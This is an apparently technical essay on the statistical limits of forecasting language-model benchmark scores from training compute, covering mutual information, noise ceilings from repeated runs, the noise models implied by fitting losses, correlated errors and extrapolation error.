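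Another option is to estimate mutual information without assuming a particular curve. The usual method measures how tightly scores cluster among models with similar inputs. It is most practical with few inputs, and for a time series Catt suggests at most three past values and at least 200 observations. The 809 models exceed that minimum, but many share a base model, and the developer labels divide them into small groups. Catt reports that, across more than 42,000 ordinary time series, those with more estimated information tended to have smaller forecast errors, with rank correlations from −0.41 to −0.72 for five of six sampling frequencies.

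### Why R² changes with the scale

Converting percentages to logits doesn't change the mutual information. Each percentage has its own logit, so the forecaster can convert in either direction, and the data processing inequality implies that neither version contains more information than the other.

R² does change, because it depends on squared distances between scores and the logit stretches some distances more than others. In the four-score example, the best forecast for each size of model is the average of its two possible scores, calculated on whichever scale the forecaster is using:

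| Scale | R² | Information by the Gaussian formula | True mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.89 | 1.11 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Logits | 0.78 | 0.76 nats | 0.69 nats |

The Gaussian formula gives two answers for the same information, and both are too high because the scores aren't normally distributed. Anyone who converts an R² into bits therefore has to say which scale they assume to be Gaussian. For Mertens and colleagues' regression, that is the logit scale.

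The example also contradicts Catt's claim that the Gaussian figure is a minimum for any process with the same covariances. The claim holds if the outcome itself is normally distributed, but other noise assumptions can raise or lower the limit.

### What a richer information set buys

Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, stresses that each information set has its own limit. Saying that 53% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores is predictable would be misleading without adding "from compute, period and developer". If a forecaster who knows the inputs X also learns Z, the information available about the score Y rises by I(Y;Z|X), which is zero if Z only repeats information already in X.

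A model's scores on other benchmarks are especially informative. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* presents BenchPress, which predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones. The dataset contains public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the possible scores filled in. BenchPress converts percentages to logits and puts every benchmark on a common scale. It then predicts each score by starting from an overall average and adding an adjustment for the model, another for the benchmark, and a correction based on two factors.

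The first of the two factors is general capability, which raises scores on all the benchmarks together. The second separates areas such as coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web searches by agents. Adding more factors made predictions of hidden scores worse. In groups of benchmarks for which every model had a score, two factors explained over 90% of the variation, though some of these groups contained only six or seven models.

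When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. A harder test used 27 newly released models and trained BenchPress only on models released before each one. The median error was 9.20 points when BenchPress was given one score for the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Part of that improvement is an artefact of the scoring, because the researchers counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 21 scores and ten are known, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real prediction errors. With one known score, the effect is negligible, so 9.20 is a fairer measure of accuracy than 2.57.

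None of the twelve methods compared in the study uses training compute, so the results can't show how much information the other scores add to a compute-based forecast. Like other forecasts from cheaper tests, BenchPress requires a trained model.

Another comparison in the study shows how easily an information set can grow unnoticed. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, was asked to predict a hidden score from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points when the names of models and benchmarks were removed, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.50 when the real names were included. The names let GPT-5.5 draw on what it had learned about those models and tests, possibly including the hidden scores themselves. This lower error might not carry over to an unreleased model.

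### Noise ceilings from repeated runs

Repeating a training run with all the known inputs unchanged lets us estimate the limit without choosing a curve. Any differences between the results must come from something those inputs leave out. Suppose each result is the sum of a part shared by the repeated runs and an independent part specific to the run. If the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the variance, no forecast based on what the runs have in common can have an R² above ρ for a single run. The highest possible correlation between forecast and result, called the noise ceiling, is therefore √ρ.

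An average over m runs is easier to predict because the run-specific parts partly cancel. The shared fraction of its variance is

R = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

and the ceiling is √R. (This R is a reliability, so R itself is the highest possible R² for the average.)

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) applies this idea to post-training, the stage that improves a model after its main training. It covers eight post-training runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of them published by different research groups. Duan gave each post-trained model 64 attempts at every competition mathematics problem and measured how much its success rate had improved. The main analysis used problems that the original model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. To estimate the ceiling, Duan repeatedly split the runs into halves and checked how well the halves' average gains agreed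 across problems.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 5 | 8 |
| Ceiling for the average of those runs | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Shared part of a single run's variance | 28% | 36% |
| Sampling noise | 5% | 7% |
| Specific to the run (the remainder) | 67% | 57% |

The ceilings of about 0.9 apply to the average over several runs. With ρ = 0.36, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.90 for eight runs, matching the estimate for Qwen2.5-Math, but only 0.60 for one run. The DeepSeek model's 28% gives 0.53 for one run and 0.81 for five. The five-run figure is below Duan's estimate of 0.89, so the division into shared and independent parts is only approximate. In the Gaussian case, a single-run R² of 0.28 would correspond to 0.16 nats, and 0.36 to 0.22 nats.

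Some of the agreement between runs is also spurious. Duan calculated every gain by subtracting the same estimate of the original model's success rate, so any error in that estimate affected all the runs in the same way. With separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84.

A noise ceiling helps to distinguish a poor predictor from an unpredictable outcome. The best signals available before post-training, such as the success rate of a larger related model, captured only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in average gains. The gains from one existing run predicted those of a new run from another group better than all the earlier signals combined, with a correlation of 0.52 versus 0.33 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 versus 0.17 for Qwen2.5-Math.

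Final accuracy was easier to predict than improvement. The earlier signals captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in accuracy, because a problem that the original model solves fairly often tends to stay easier. The LessWrong analysis of larger models also tried to predict improvement, which may partly explain why it found so little predictability.

None of these figures is a ceiling for forecasting benchmark scores from compute, data and architecture. Duan studied gains on individual problems, and much of the variation would cancel in an average over a whole test. The runs also used different data and algorithms, so the ceilings apply to a forecaster who knows the original model and the problem but not the training recipe. A forecaster who also knew the recipe might predict part of the run-specific 57–67%.

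To estimate the limit on how accurately benchmark scores can be forecast, a developer would have to train several models with identical inputs but different random seeds, then compare the spread of their scores with the spread across models in general. This is affordable for small models, but for a frontier model it would require paying for several full-size training runs.

### Limits on models are not limits on forecasts

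Many papers use the same mathematics to bound how well a model could perform, which is separate from how well anyone could predict its score. Majumdar's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where X is the prompt and Y is the correct output. It uses the data processing inequality to prove that a model's output can't contain more information about the correct answer than the prompt does. For a forecast, X is instead the set of training inputs and Y is the benchmark score.

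The limit on a model's score can be very different from the limit on forecasting that score. On a test of 10,000 fair coin flips, no model can expect to score above 50%, because the questions contain no information about the answers. But the score is easy to forecast. Its standard deviation is only half a percentage point, so it will almost certainly be between 48% and 52%. In arithmetic, the answer to every problem follows from the question, so a perfect score is possible, but a forecaster may have little idea how a particular model will do.

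Two limits, both conditional entropies, are easy to confuse in scaling laws. The constant E in the Chinchilla formula estimates the entropy of the next token given the preceding text. The other limit is the uncertainty about a benchmark score given the training inputs, which could be large even if a forecaster knew E exactly.

Other theorems limit performance in terms of memory, data or reasoning:

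- *The Cost of Compression* (2026) considers a model with a fixed number of bits for storing facts. Storing more facts leaves fewer bits for each, so errors on the stored facts can rise even as the model covers more questions.
- *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) shows that a model must make some errors if it extracts less information about the answer than the question demands.
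- *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) bounds the lowest achievable error as a function of parameters and training tokens, for one particular way of generating the data.
- Stone (2025), in *Why bigger training sets must yield diminishing returns*, argues that adding one item to a training set of n items provides at most ½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits of new information. After a million items, that is less than a millionth of a bit.

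Such results could help a forecaster choose a curve that flattens plausibly or stops at a plausible ceiling. They don't give the spread of real models' scores around that curve, which H(Y|X) measures.

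## How noise assumptions change the limit

The limit on a forecast depends on how far real scores scatter around the curve. To estimate that scatter, a forecaster needs a noise model, which is a set of assumptions about the residuals' measurement scale, shape, spread and correlation. Some of these assumptions change the fitted curve, and others change the prediction interval. Some change only the information-theoretic bound, so the bound can change even when forecasting has become no easier or harder.

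### Percentage points or logits

Among the major developers in the MMLU-Pro regression by Mertens and colleagues, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 logits, so the gap between those two models is

log₁₀(41) × 0.79 = 1.27 logits

In a normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. If the residuals are normal, their standard deviation is therefore 1.27/2.56 ≈ 0.5 logits.

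To convert a small spread in logits to percentage points, multiply it by p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve at score p. This gives about 12 pp at a score of 50% but only 4.5 pp at 90%. (These are scores corrected for guessing. On a test with ten options per question, the spread in raw scores is nine-tenths as large.)

Noise need not be constant in logits. Cai and colleagues assume a beta distribution, whose variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ) for an expected score μ and a constant φ that differs by benchmark. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the Apple study, uses a power law that becomes a straight line when the score Q is converted to ln(−ln Q). The researchers fitted it by least squares with a closed-form solution, which implies constant noise on that scale. The table compares four noise models, all with the same spread at a score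 of 50%.

| Standard deviation in pp at a score of | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in percentage points | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Constant in logits | 4.5 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Beta distribution, constant φ | 7.4 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Constant in ln(−ln Q) | 8.2 | 12.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

For a forecast of 50%, constant noise in percentage points gives a 95% prediction interval of 26–74%, and constant noise in logits gives nearly the same interval, 27–73%. For a forecast of 90%, constant noise in percentage points gives 66–114%, which includes impossible scores above 100%, while constant noise in logits gives 77–96%.

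The scale also affects the fitted curve, because it determines which misses count most. A model that scores 98% when the curve gives 99% misses by 0.70 logits, while one that scores 49% when the curve gives 50% misses by 0.04. Both misses are one percentage point, but under squared error in logits the first counts about 300 times as much as the second. A few models near the ceiling can therefore dominate a logit fit.

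Noise that is symmetrical in logits becomes asymmetrical when converted to percentages. With a forecast of 90% and a spread of 0.5 logits, half of all models would score above 90%, but the average score would be about 89%, because the misses below the forecast are larger than those above it. A curve fitted in logits and converted back therefore gives the median score, which differs slightly from the mean.

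Mertens and colleagues tested their choice of scale by replacing the odds y/(1 − y) with yᵛ/(1 − yᵛ), where v was 0.7 or 1.2, which stretches one end of the scale more than the other. The results were very similar. This suggests that the slope and the shares of variation don't depend much on the choice of scale, but it doesn't show that the scatter is equally wide at every score.

### What each fitting loss assumes

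Researchers fit a curve by minimising a fitting loss, which turns each residual r into a penalty and is unrelated to a language model's training loss. Choosing a penalty amounts to choosing a noise model. Normal noise has a density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), so the curve that makes the data most probable has the smallest total squared error. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with a density proportional to exp(−|r|/b), so the curve that makes the data most probable has the smallest total absolute error. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin point out that the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes under squared error and the median under absolute error.

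The difference matters when there are outliers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but notes that such spikes can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test questions. Suppose 46 models score 36% and one scores 83%. The outlier raises the mean by one point and leaves the median unchanged. It also produces a standard deviation of 7 points, so an interval based on squared errors would be wide even though 46 of the 47 scores are identical.

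Most scaling-law fits use a compromise called Huber loss:

½r² if |r| ≤ δ

δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

The Huber loss penalises small residuals by their square and large ones in proportion to their size. The matching noise distribution has a normal centre and Laplace tails, and the threshold δ determines where the tails begin.

According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, the most common Huber threshold is 0.001 on the difference between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, or about 0.1% of the loss. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 0.05, which is 50 times as large. If the residuals were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the smaller threshold would put 84% of runs in the linear part of the Huber function, where only the direction of a miss affects the fit. The larger would put practically every run in the squared part. Both would be reported as Huber fits, but the smaller threshold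 would give something close to a median fit and the larger something close to a mean fit.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) ties the threshold δ to the noise. It sets δ equal to the standard deviation when the data are pure Gaussian noise, and makes δ large when noise is small compared with the signal, so the fit becomes ordinary least squares. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) instead tries thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and keeps 0.001, which gave the best R². This treats the noise model as a tuning setting, and R² is a poor measure of noise shape because it is calculated from squared errors.

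Fitting curves with different losses can also make them harder to compare. The Apple study fitted the broken power law with Huber loss and the simple power law with least squares, so the simple law's lower average error on larger runs may be partly due to the fitting method.

Poor optimisation can have a similar effect. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that, on four published sets of training runs, a procedure close to the standard one gave a fitting loss 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Two noise models may then appear to disagree only because the fitting software stopped at different points.

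None of these methods gives a prediction interval by itself. A forecaster who fits a curve with Huber loss and then adds 1.96 standard deviations on each side has used one noise model for the curve and another for the interval.

### The same variance, different limits

The table compares three noise distributions with the same variance. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has very heavy tails, so extreme forecast errors are much more common than under normal noise. Half-widths and absolute errors are in standard deviations, and squared errors are multiples of the variance.

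| | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of 95% interval | 1.96 | 2.12 | 1.84 |
| Half-width of 99% interval | 2.58 | 3.26 | 3.37 |
| Lowest mean absolute error | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Lowest mean squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy bound on squared error | 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Student-t noise has the narrowest 95% interval and the widest 99% interval. A few extreme misses account for much of its variance, so most of the other residuals must be small. A forecaster who wrongly assumes normal noise would barely notice the mistake at 95% but be badly overconfident at 99%.

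The last two rows are easy to confuse. The lowest possible squared error is the variance of the noise, which is the same in all three columns. The entropy bound, exp(2h)/(2πe), equals that variance only for normal noise. It falls below the variance for heavy-tailed noise, which has a lower entropy h than normal noise of equal variance. For residuals with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the bound on the typical error falls from 0.50 logits to 0.41 under Student-t noise, but no forecaster can get below 0.50 in either case.

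The shape of the noise does change other limits. The lowest possible mean absolute error is a fifth lower under Student-t noise than under normal noise. The lowest expected log loss also falls, by 0.07 nats for Laplace noise and 0.19 for Student-t, but only for a forecaster who knows the shape of the noise. A normal forecast with the correct mean and variance incurs a divergence penalty, in Catt's proof, of exactly the same size, which cancels the reduction.

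The noise assumption also changes the estimate of how much information the inputs contain about scores. Mertens and colleagues explain 53% of the variation in scores, which corresponds to 0.38 nats of mutual information if scores and inputs are jointly Gaussian. With independent noise that has heavier tails, the figure could be as high as 0.45 nats for Laplace noise and 0.57 for Student-t noise, even though R² and the squared error stay the same. These are upper limits because the exact figure also depends on the distribution of the predicted scores.

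All these comparisons hold the variance fixed. But the published evidence on MMLU-Pro is a gap between percentiles, and matching that instead gives a different ranking:

| Noise shape with a 10th–90th percentile gap of 1.27 logits | Standard deviation | Half-width of 95% interval | Interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.97 | 27–73% |
| Laplace | 0.56 | 1.18 | 23–77% |
| Student-t | 0.67 | 1.24 | 23–77% |

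The spread of 0.5 logits depends on assuming normal noise. If the noise has heavy tails, the same 41-fold gap implies a larger standard deviation and a wider 95% interval.

### Uneven spread

Scores may also be more predictable for some models than for others. Suppose half of all models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 2 pp and the other half with 12 pp. The root mean squared error of the best forecast is

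√((2² + 12²)/2) = 8.6 pp

The entropy bound gives only √(2 × 12) = 4.9 pp. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the spread, so averaging it across the groups gives the geometric mean of their spreads, which is lower than the root-mean-square of 8.6 pp. As with heavy tails, the gap between 4.9 and 8.6 exists because the bound is loose, and no better method could close it.

The uneven spread matters more for the interval. If a forecaster assumes a spread of 8.6 pp for every model, the 95% intervals are ±16.9 pp. They contain almost all the scores in the first group but only 84% in the second. Overall coverage is 92%, close to the intended 95%. A forecaster who can tell the groups apart would use ±3.9 pp for the first and ±23.5 pp for the second, and cover 95% of each.

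If a forecaster can't tell predictable models from unpredictable ones, their combined residuals would look like one heavy-tailed distribution. About 1.6% of residuals would be more than three standard deviations from the curve, compared with 1.4% for Student-t noise and 0.3% for normal noise. Heavy tails may therefore be a sign that some unrecorded input, such as the amount of fine-tuning, separates the two groups. Recording that input would make the forecast intervals more useful even if the average squared error stayed the same.

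The choice of scale can produce a similar effect. *Practical Scaling Laws* reports heavy-tailed residuals near saturation, where taking logarithms turns small absolute errors in loss into large fractional errors. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses Huber loss with a threshold of 0.001 partly to limit the influence of uneven noise. This can keep the noisiest runs from distorting the fitted curve, but it doesn't show which forecasts need wider intervals. Weighting each run by the inverse of its variance does account for how noise differs between runs. In the example, a model from the first group would count 36 times as much as one from the second.

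### Errors that models share

Standard formulas treat residuals as independent, but the residuals of models that share a base model or a developer are probably correlated.

Zhang and colleagues list the base models that appear at least ten times in their leaderboard data. In the period up to June 2024, ten base models account for 436 entries, including 167 versions of Llama 3 8B and 132 of Mistral 7B. Suppose the residuals of two models with the same base have a correlation of ρ, and that models with different bases are independent. For estimating an average, n models are then worth

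n / (1 + ρ(Σm²/n − 1))

independent ones, where m is the number of models that share each base. With ρ = 0.1, the 436 models are worth about 37 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.3, about 13. Nobody has published the real correlation. The 167 versions of Llama 3 8B also have the same recorded compute, so on their own they reveal nothing about how scores rise with compute.

Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer to allow for shared errors. They estimate a slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.192 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 1.17. If all 809 residuals were independent with a spread of 0.5 logits, the standard error would be only about 0.02, or perhaps 0.04 after allowing for the overlap between compute and developer. By this rough calculation, the 809 models give as precise an estimate of the slope as 8 to 30 independent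 ones would.

Shared errors can make a forecast better or worse, depending on whose model it is. For a known developer, the shared part is predictable from its earlier models. For a new one, it is an extra source of uncertainty. The constants that Mertens and colleagues estimate for the ten major developers range from 0.28 to 1.41 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Adding that to the 0.5 logits of scatter within developers gives

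√(0.50² + 0.36²) = 0.62 logits

The 95% interval around a forecast of 50% would widen from 27–73% to 23–77%. This probably overstates the difference between developers, because some of the variation among the estimated constants is sampling error.

A family constant captures only some of this dependence. Cai and colleagues assume that, once the family is known, the remaining errors are independent across its models and across each model's benchmark scores. But if one training run goes unusually well, the model will probably beat its forecast on several benchmarks at once. Each benchmark's interval could then be the right width while the chance of missing on many benchmarks together is much higher than the noise model implies.

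### Error in the compute figures

So far the noise has been in the scores. Random error in an input has a different effect, because it flattens the fitted curve:

observed slope = true slope × V/(V + U)

Errors in the recorded compute figures shrink the estimated slope by a factor of V/(V + U), where V is the variance of true log compute among the models and U is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true slope is 0.79 logits and the compute figures are typically wrong by a factor of three, or 0.48 on the log₁₀ scale. If true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the observed slope is 0.64. If the standard deviation is only half an order of magnitude, the slope falls to 0.41. Adding more models with equally poor figures would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

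These errors also add scatter to the residuals. In the wider sample, the added scatter would be about 0.34 logits, which would account for nearly half the variance if the residuals have a spread of 0.5 logits. Part of the apparently unpredictable variation between models would then come from not knowing how much compute they used, and better records would remove that part.

This probably has little effect on the overall slope in the MMLU-Pro data, because only 16 of the 809 models rely on LifeArchitect.ai's estimates. In the rerun without them, a compute increase of 1.9 orders of magnitude accounted for 1.5 logits, which is again 0.79 logits per tenfold increase. This is only a rough check, because the total in that comparison is inconsistent.

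Errors in the compute estimates could matter more among the larger half of the major developers' models, where the slope is 0.47. But even if all 16 estimates were for models in that group of 61 and were typically wrong by a factor of three, they would lower a slope of 0.79 only to about 0.64, assuming a spread in compute of half an order of magnitude. Some of the remaining drop to 0.47 may be real.

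Some input errors don't flatten the slope. For example, fine-tuned models are assigned their base models' token counts, and the true counts scatter around those values. If the differences are unrelated to the size of the base model, they add noise without changing the slope. Where both counts were available, the differences were usually modest.

Whether a flattened slope is a problem depends on how accurately the forecaster knows the next model's compute. The flattened slope is right for an outsider whose compute figure is as unreliable as those in the data, because an unusually high estimate is probably too high. A developer knows its own compute accurately, so the same slope would lead it to underestimate the gain from scaling up.

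### Forecasting the attainable score

Symmetrical noise models exclude errors that go in only one direction. Lourie and colleagues list a finite tuning budget among the sources of error in measured losses, and poor tuning can only make a model's loss higher than it could have been. The effect on a forecast depends on which models are worse tuned. If the small models are, the curve starts too high and falls too steeply, so forecasts for large models are too optimistic. If the large models are, as can happen because each tuning trial takes more compute, the curve falls too slowly and the forecasts are too pessimistic.

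Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by forecasting something other than the average. They estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute would not exceed, and treat this as the attainable score. Their data cover about 5,000 existing and 2,400 newly tested models on six benchmarks. They fit an S-shaped curve in log compute by minimising a smoothed version of the pinball loss, where r is the observed score minus the curve:

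0.98 × r if the model is above the curve

0.02 × |r| if the model is below it

The pinball loss weights a model's distance above the curve 49 times as heavily as the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above it. With equal weights, the loss would be half the absolute error and the curve would be the median.

The 98th percentile is a better measure of what is attainable than the highest observed score, which tends to rise as more models are trained, even if the models don't improve. If the average score is 50% and residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the best of ten models would typically score about 68%, the best of 100 about 78% and the best of 1,000 about 83%. The 98th percentile is 73% however many models there are, and it is less sensitive to a single contaminated model.

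At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable score is 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 83% on IFEval. The curve fitted earlier to nine open models gives 42% on MMLU-Pro at that compute. The models and test conditions differ, but much of the 14-point gap arises because the earlier curve estimates a typical model's score, while the attainable score is what a very good model could reach.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting each boundary to one period and checking it on the next. The share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98% on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. Too many newer models scored above the boundary on MATH Level 5, particularly in the earliest comparison, and to a lesser extent on IFEval. The mathematics boundary rose mainly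 at high compute.

An error of two points can mean that 4% of new models are above the boundary instead of the intended 2%. In the other direction, the error can never exceed two points, because no more than 100% of models can be below the boundary, so a boundary that was far too high would pass the test. The pinball loss helps guard against this because it also measures how far models are from the boundary, and it too stayed stable on those four benchmarks.

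Including compute reduced the coverage error on later models, averaged over all six benchmarks, from 3.6 points with a constant boundary to 2.2 with the S-curve. The boundaries also mostly held for the newly tested models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, with the main exceptions again on MATH Level 5.

This evidence is limited as a guide to frontier forecasting for two reasons. The tests between periods covered only the range of compute found in both, so they involved no extrapolation. The stability also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. On an older version of the leaderboard, the boundaries for several benchmarks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third period, extra compute brought little or no gain on any of the six benchmarks except MMLU.

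A stable boundary describes the top of the distribution of released models. A developer's next model could fall well below it, so the boundary's stability also doesn't narrow the prediction interval for a particular model.

### Choosing between noise models

The first check is to plot the residuals. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking for systematic patterns, which may mean that the curve is missing a change of regime or an effect of the data mixture. If the residuals look random, their size can help in choosing between percentage points and logits. Residuals that shrink in percentage points as scores approach 0 or 100%, but keep the same spread in logits, support assuming constant noise in logits.

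Held-out models provide a stronger test. Average log loss on them shows which noise model assigned the most probability to the observed scores, provided all the forecasts are densities on the same scale. Checking coverage separately for small and large models, and for low and high scores, can reveal uneven spread that a good overall figure hides. Holding out whole developers or base models tests for shared errors. If the errors are much larger than when single models are held out at random, the random test was easier because the fit included close relatives of the held-out models. Refitting without the estimated compute figures tests for input error.

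These checks need a lot of data, especially for the tails. In a sample of 61 models with independent errors, normal noise would produce no residuals beyond three standard deviations about 85% of the time, and Student-t noise would produce none about 43% of the time. Finding none is therefore only weak evidence for normal noise over Student-t noise. With 809 independent models, the difference would be clear, with about 2 such residuals expected under normal noise and 11 under Student-t noise. Even that sample would barely separate Laplace from Student-t noise. Those two differ mainly beyond five standard deviations, where they would produce about 0.7 and 2.6 residuals. The real evidence is weaker still because some models are related, so their errors are not independent.

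Coverage is just as hard to verify in small samples. If ten models are independent and their 95% intervals are correct, all ten intervals will contain the true scores 60% of the time. If the intervals really cover only 85%, this will still happen 20% of the time. Cai and colleagues found that nearly all intervals for about ten held-out models contained the score, which is therefore compatible with intervals that are somewhat too narrow. On average, one model in 50 should score above the 98% boundary, and finding two wouldn't show that the boundary had moved.

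Repeated fits to the same data can give a false impression of having solved this problem. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) reports 2,025 test forecasts on published compute frontiers, but notes that they aren't independent, because each fit typically uses 91% of the measurements on its frontier. The paper also finds that those frontiers couldn't confirm or refute a ceiling predicted by its theory, even if the noise for each model were reduced to 0.002 nats, because the measurements don't extend far enough along the curve.

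## Why error grows beyond the largest model observed

To predict the performance of a model larger than any in the data, a forecaster has to extend the fitted curve, and any error in its slope produces a larger forecast error with each tenfold increase in compute. This growth in error is easiest to calculate for a straight line, such as logits against the logarithm of compute. Loss is harder to extrapolate because its curve flattens towards a floor that nobody has observed.

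### The variance of a straight-line forecast

Suppose the result of each training run is y = β₀ + β₁x + ε, where x is log₁₀ of compute and ε is independent noise with standard deviation σ. Least squares draws a line with slope b through the average point (x̄, ȳ), so the forecast for a new run at x* is

ŷ = ȳ + b(x* − x̄)

The variance of the forecast error, whose square root set the width of the earlier prediction interval for Qwen2.5-72B, has three parts:

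- The new run has its own noise, with variance σ².
- The average result, ȳ, carries the noise of n runs, which has variance σ²/n.
- The estimated slope, b, has variance σ²/Σ(x − x̄)². The forecast multiplies any error in the slope by the distance x* − x̄, so this part is σ²(x* − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)².

The new run's noise is independent of the earlier runs, and the errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, so the variances add up:

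σ²[1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²]

For five runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, x̄ is 20 and Σ(x − x̄)² is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the variance is σ²(1 + 0.2 + 16/10) = 2.8σ², which gives a standard error of 1.67σ. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the variance is σ²(1 + 0.2 + 36/10) = 4.8σ², and the standard error is 2.19σ.

| Compute of the new run | Standard error of the curve | Standard error for the new run |
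|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP (centre of the data) | 0.45σ | 1.10σ |
| 10²² FLOP (largest run) | 0.77σ | 1.26σ |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.34σ | 1.67σ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.95σ | 2.19σ |

At the centre of the data, most of the forecast error comes from the new run's own noise, but at 10²⁶ FLOP, uncertainty in the fitted curve makes up 79% of the variance.

The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same five runs. That leaves three degrees of freedom, so a 95% prediction interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. If σ is 0.1 logits, the interval around a 70% forecast runs from 58% to 80% at 10²⁴ FLOP and from 54% to 82% at 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures assume normally distributed noise and a linear relation.

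### Why errors at the ends do the most damage

The same forecast can also be written as a weighted sum of the five results. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues use these weights to work out how an error in one run affects the extrapolation. The weight of run j is

1/n + (x* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)/Σ(x − x̄)²

| Run | Weight in the forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP | Weight in the forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP |
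|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Suppose y is the logarithm of loss, and poor tuning makes the smallest model's loss 1% too high. With a weight of −1.0, that error makes the forecast loss at 10²⁶ FLOP 1% too low. The same error in the largest run would make the forecast 1.4% too high, while in the middle run it would change the forecast by only 0.2%.

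The squared weights add up to 1.8 at the first target and 3.8 at the second. These totals are the curve's contribution to the variance at each target. The smallest and largest runs account for about three-quarters of each total, and they are also the hardest to tune well.

### The floor trades off against the exponent

For a single input, the usual law for loss is L = E + A/C^α, where E is the floor. If E were known, ln(L − E) would be a straight line in ln C and the calculation above would apply. But forecasters normally have to estimate E from runs whose loss is still well above it.

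Here are two invented curves, with C in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP:

Curve 1: L = 1.7 + 1.5/C^0.15

Curve 2: L = 1.6 + 1.59/C^0.133

| Compute | Curve 1 | Curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.20 | 3.19 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.45 | 2.46 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.79 | 1.74 |

Curve 2 has a lower floor, so more of its loss is reducible. It still passes close to the same points because its exponent is smaller, which makes the reducible loss shrink more slowly. At the five compute levels from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, the curves never differ by more than 0.5%. If losses vary by about that much from run to run, five runs aren't enough to reliably tell the curves apart.

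By 10²⁶ FLOP, the two curves' predicted losses differ by 0.057 nats, or about 3%. Near the midpoint of the steep link function in the earlier example, that difference would change a benchmark forecast by roughly 10 points. Reaching a loss of 1.75 would take 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP under Curve 1 but 5 × 10²⁵ under Curve 2, about 140 times less.

Lourie and colleagues found this problem in real training runs. They fitted scaling laws to separate samples, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely, and the floor determines the forecast for sizes far enough beyond the data.

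Assumptions about the floor can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that place normalisation layers differently. These layers keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Pre-norm, which puts them before each block, scaled better than post-norm over the sizes tested. In the extrapolated curves, pre-norm stayed ahead if the two designs shared a floor, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each had its own. Both assumptions predicted the largest models tested about equally well, so the data couldn't show which was right.

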